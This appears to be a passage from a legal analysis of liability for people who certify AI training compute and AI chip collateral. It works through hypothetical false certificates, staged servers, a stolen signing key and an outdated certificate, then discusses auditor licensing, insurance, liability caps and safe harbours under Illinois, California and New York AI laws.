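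Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation the cluster performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The developer drafts a certificate for the cloud operator to sign:

"The training run used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. We have checked this figure against our usage records."

The operator signs without opening the records. The true figure is 1.3 × 10^26. A bank named in the certificate then lends the developer $50 million, having insisted that the model fall outside the Illinois Act.

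Both sentences are false. The operator could easily have caught the error in the first, because 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP would take this cluster about 46 days, and the operator's own invoices would show about 75. The second is more serious, because the operator knew that it had not checked anything. Under the reasoning in *Ultramares*, that could be fraud, and the bank would not need to show that the operator owed it a duty of care. The bank could probably show such a duty under section 552, because the certificate named the bank, but in New York it would also need to show some direct dealing with the operator.

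The bank may find it harder to prove how much the false figure cost it. Suppose the developer fails because nobody buys its model, and the bank loses $30 million. The model would have sold no better if training had used less computing. A negligence claim might therefore recover only the losses caused by the developer falling under the Act, such as a penalty that left less money for creditors. But an English court could award the full $30 million for deceit if the bank would have refused the loan without the false figure.

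The Illinois penalties would apply to the developer, not the operator. But if the developer sent the certificate to a federal agency and the operator knew it would, the operator could face prosecution for the statement about checking.

### An inspector sees staged servers

A borrower offers a lender 10,000 AI chips as security for a $150 million loan. The chips are supposedly worth $25,000 each, or $250 million in total. An inspector hired for the loan compares the serial numbers on the servers with a list and certifies that 10,000 working chips are present, but the servers supposed to hold 8,000 of them are dummies.

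The certificate is false even though the inspector believed it. If the inspector had written only "We matched the labels on the servers with the borrower's list", the certificate would have been true, and the lender might have asked for a better test.

A court would probably find the inspector careless. With four-fifths of the chips fake, an inspector who switched on five random servers and ran a calculation on each would miss the fraud only about once in 3,000 inspections. The charges over Super Micro's alleged dummies have also made this kind of deception widely known. The inspector would have a much better defence if only 1 percent of the servers were fake, or if the borrower had secretly connected the dummies to real chips elsewhere so that they passed the test.

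The inspector knew who the lender was and what the loan was for, so the lender should have no trouble showing a duty under section 552. Suppose the borrower then fails and chip prices fall by 40 percent:

- If the certificate had been true, the chips would still be worth $150 million, enough to repay the loan.
- The 2,000 real chips are worth $30 million, so the lender loses $120 million.

The inspector could therefore owe the whole $120 million, despite the fall in prices, unless the lender was also careless or local law assigned part of the loss to the insolvent borrower. An honest inspector is unlikely to face criminal charges. If the certificate also went to the Commerce Department, the department could in principle impose a civil export penalty on the inspector, though it would be more likely to penalize the people who staged the servers.

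### A stolen key signs a report

Suppose a chip maker uses a secret key to vouch for a batch of chips. To check whether a report came from one of those chips, lenders can ask the maker's online service whether the key is valid. On May 1 a thief copies the key and uses it to sign reports that a borrower's data centre holds 2,000 of the chips, when in fact those chips do not exist. The maker learns of the theft on May 10 but does not withdraw the key until May 24. A lender checks the service and lends $20 million on May 5, checks again and lends another $30 million on May 20, and loses the full $50 million.

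The thief's reports are forgeries, so the maker would not ordinarily be liable for them. But it may be liable for telling the lender that the key was valid.

When the maker answered "valid" on May 5, it did not know about the theft. If "valid" meant only that the maker had not withdrawn the key, the answer was true. If it meant that any report signed with the key came from a real chip, the answer was false but honest, and the lender would have to prove that the maker had been careless, for example in how it stored the key. By May 20 the maker knew that forged reports were possible and was still answering "valid". That was misleading under either meaning, and probably reckless, unless the maker had a good reason for the delay and had warned users.

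The lender would have a strong claim for the second loan. A claim for the first would depend on proof of carelessness, on whether the maker knew that lenders used the service for loans of this kind, and on any limits in the service's terms. A chip maker has no auditor's licence that could be revoked, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act if the maker had exaggerated the security of its chips.

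### A true certificate goes out of date

On June 1 a certifier accurately reports that a model has used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer trains it for another week on the 50,000-chip cluster, adding about 1.2 × 10^25 and bringing the total to 1.07 × 10^26. Illinois and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, so the model is now over it. A lender reads the certificate on June 10 and makes a $10 million loan.

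The lender would normally have no claim, because the certificate was true when the certifier signed it and a certifier does not ordinarily promise that nothing will change. The lender could have asked for a new figure on the day of the loan.

The answer could change if the certifier knew on June 1 that another week of training was planned. A lender told that the total was just under the threshold would want to know that it was about to rise, so omitting this could be misleading. Certifiers can avoid the problem by stating exactly when they measured the total and whether training is continuing.

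A certifier's duty is less clear if it learns of the extra training only afterwards. In *Fischer v. Kletz* (1967), a federal judge in New York let investors proceed with a claim against an audit firm that had allegedly found errors in accounts it had certified and failed to disclose them. Those accounts had been wrong from the start, so the case gives only limited support to a lender whose certificate was originally correct. The lender's claim would be stronger if the certifier had agreed to report changes, or knew that the lender was about to rely on the old figure.

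| Case | False? | Fault | Duty to the lender | Loss the lender could recover | Likely sanction for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator signs a draft | Yes, about both the total and the check | Careless about the total; probably fraudulent about the check | Probably; not needed for fraud | Only what the wrong total caused, but more for deceit in England | None under the Illinois Act; possible prosecution if it knew a federal agency would receive it |
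| Inspector sees staged servers | Yes | Probably careless | Yes | Up to $120 million | Probably none |
| Stolen key signs a report | Reports forged; the maker's answer was misleading by May 20 | Uncertain on May 5; probably reckless on May 20 | Depends on what the maker knew about users; not needed for fraud | $30 million, and perhaps the first $20 million | Possible action for deceptive security claims |
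| Certificate goes out of date | No | None, unless it hid planned training | To be accurate on June 1; perhaps to correct it later | Normally nothing | None |

### Does an auditor required by law owe the public a duty?

In the four cases a lender lost money, but an AI audit law is meant to prevent a different kind of harm. Suppose a developer's published plan under the Illinois Act requires weapons tests for any model trained with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer understates the model's training compute and skips the tests. The auditor carelessly accepts the figure and certifies that the developer followed its plan. Someone then uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills 60 people, and the victims' families sue the auditor.

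The argument for a duty of care has five steps:

1. The Act is meant to protect people like the victims. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so investors would have a much weaker argument.
2. The auditor has duties of its own under the Act. The Illinois General Assembly did not merely tell developers to buy an audit. The Act also states that the third party "shall" follow generally accepted auditing standards and produce a report. The auditor cannot easily claim that its only obligations come from its contract. But because the Act sets no penalty for auditors, a court might infer that legislators meant to regulate only developers.
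3. The families can use ordinary negligence law. The Act gives them no right to sue for a violation, but it also leaves existing rights and remedies alone. They can therefore rely on the general rules about physical harm and use the Act as evidence of whom the audit was meant to protect.
4. The auditor should have recognised that its work was necessary for other people's safety, as section 324A requires. This is hard to deny when catastrophic risk is the subject of the audit.
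5. The auditor's carelessness was connected to the deaths in one of the ways that section 324A recognises. This is the weakest step. Many courts hold that an inspector who overlooks a danger has not increased it, and the auditor did not take over the developer's job of testing the model. The families would probably have to show that the developer relied on the audit. It did not, because it already knew that the total was false.

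The argument is therefore much stronger against an auditor whose client made an honest mistake. If the developer's safety team miscounted and skipped the tests because the auditor confirmed the total, the families could show reliance. If the developer lied, the families would have to argue that the state relied on the report. That argument fits section 311 better, because the section covers harm from action that the recipient of false information takes. But a developer in Illinois does not need the state's permission to release a model, so the state may have taken no action. A court might not treat the state's failure to investigate as enough.

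This result is awkward because the public needs an auditor most when a developer is dishonest. Illinois could fix this by making careless auditors liable for physical harm that the state could have prevented with an accurate report.

People who lost only money might turn to section 552(3), the wider rule for certifiers with a public duty. They would still have to show that they relied on the audit and that the Act was meant to protect them in that kind of transaction. Most lenders and investors would find the second point hard to show, because the Act is about mass deaths and property damage.

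Three objections apply even where the auditor's client made an honest mistake.

The victims never read the audit, but *Perrett* shows that a claim for physical harm does not require that. An older case, *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), supports the auditor. A company had contracted to supply water to a city's fire hydrants but allegedly failed to provide enough pressure, and a warehouse burned down. Cardozo held that the company owed the warehouse's owner no duty because it had only withheld a benefit. An AI auditor could argue that it too had only failed to protect the public. The families could reply that the auditor did more than that, because it signed a false report that persuaded the developer to skip the tests.

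A false certificate could also harm thousands of people who have no connection with one another. Physical injury at least identifies the people who can claim, which a fall in share prices across a whole market may not. The total claims could still bankrupt any audit firm, which is a reason to require insurance or cap the firm's liability. It is a weaker reason to hold that the firm owed no duty of care, because that argument would protect an auditor most when its mistake could kill the most people.

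Causation is the most serious of the three. Between the false report and the deaths come decisions by the developer, possibly the state, and a criminal. The criminal's involvement need not defeat the claim, because courts can hold someone responsible for failing to guard against the very crime that made their carelessness dangerous. The families must still prove that an accurate report would probably have saved the victims. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that an accurate report would have led to the missing tests, and a 70 percent chance that the tests would have stopped the release:

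0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

At 42 percent, the families lose under the usual rule, which requires more than 50 percent. If an accurate report would have led to the tests 80 percent of the time, the figure would be 56 percent and they could win. A certifier whose approval the developer needed before release would be easier to sue, because it could itself have stopped the release.

### How lawmakers could design the liability

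Licensing would let a regulator punish a certifier without waiting for a victim to sue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), third-party AI audits had arisen only recently, to create trust in AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as setting minimum standards for these audits.

Under AB 1405, auditors register by supplying information and paying a fee, without having to pass an exam. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may still treat a registration number as proof of competence. SB 813 is stricter because the state must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise before designating it. But a stricter test would admit fewer firms, and they could charge more. It could also exclude many of the best-qualified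 people, who may have recently worked for the developers they would be auditing.

Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, which is that a certifier may owe $120 million and have only $1 million. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Neither Illinois nor California requires AI auditors to have it. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to check the auditor's methods, and a small lender may be unable to check them itself. But insurers have little experience of losses from AI audits, so they may set premiums too high or too low, or refuse cover. A $50 million policy would also cover only 5 percent of a $1 billion disaster.

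Capping liability would make insurance easier to buy. Coffee's proposal to cap gatekeepers' liability at a multiple of their fees would work reasonably well for a letter about chips pledged for a loan, because the lender can refuse a certifier whose cap is too low. It would work badly for catastrophic harm. An auditor paid $2 million a year with a cap of ten times its fee would owe at most $20 million, or 2 percent of the $1 billion in property damage at which the Illinois definition begins. Victims of an AI accident cannot negotiate a higher cap beforehand. Lawmakers could cap claims for financial loss caused by carelessness and leave fraud and personal injury uncapped, but the uncapped part would be the hardest to insure.

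The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a safe harbour for developers. The 2025 version of the bill would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a state-approved private organisation had certified. At one stage, the bill's own summary described a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Pillsbury called the idea a "certification shield".

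Supporters of safe harbours want to encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily by offering them a predictable legal position in return. But developers may look for whichever certifier grants the protection most easily. Immunity would also leave injured people with a claim only against the certifier, which probably has far less money. Even a presumption in the developer's favour could be hard to disprove if the evidence is in the developer's files. Legislators dropped the protection and made a proper audit count only as relevant evidence. Careful developers still get some benefit, but a court can ignore an audit that was superficial or false.

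If a regulator assigned the auditor, developers could not choose a lenient one. Random assignment was one of several changes that together reduced false reports in the Gujarat trial. Developers in Illinois, however, choose and pay their own auditors. The White House accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

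Assigning auditors could be harder for AI than for pollution. Hundreds of factories needed similar measurements, whereas only a few companies train the largest models, and few outsiders know how to audit them. A developer may also object to showing its most valuable secrets to a firm it did not choose, especially one that also works for a competitor. A government that picks auditors could favour political allies or demand lenient reports about companies it supports.

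A state could reduce these problems by choosing at random from auditors it had already approved, and by letting the developer reject one that had a real conflict of interest. California could use the list of approved organisations that SB 813 will produce. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their AI laws, and they could collect audit fees the same way.
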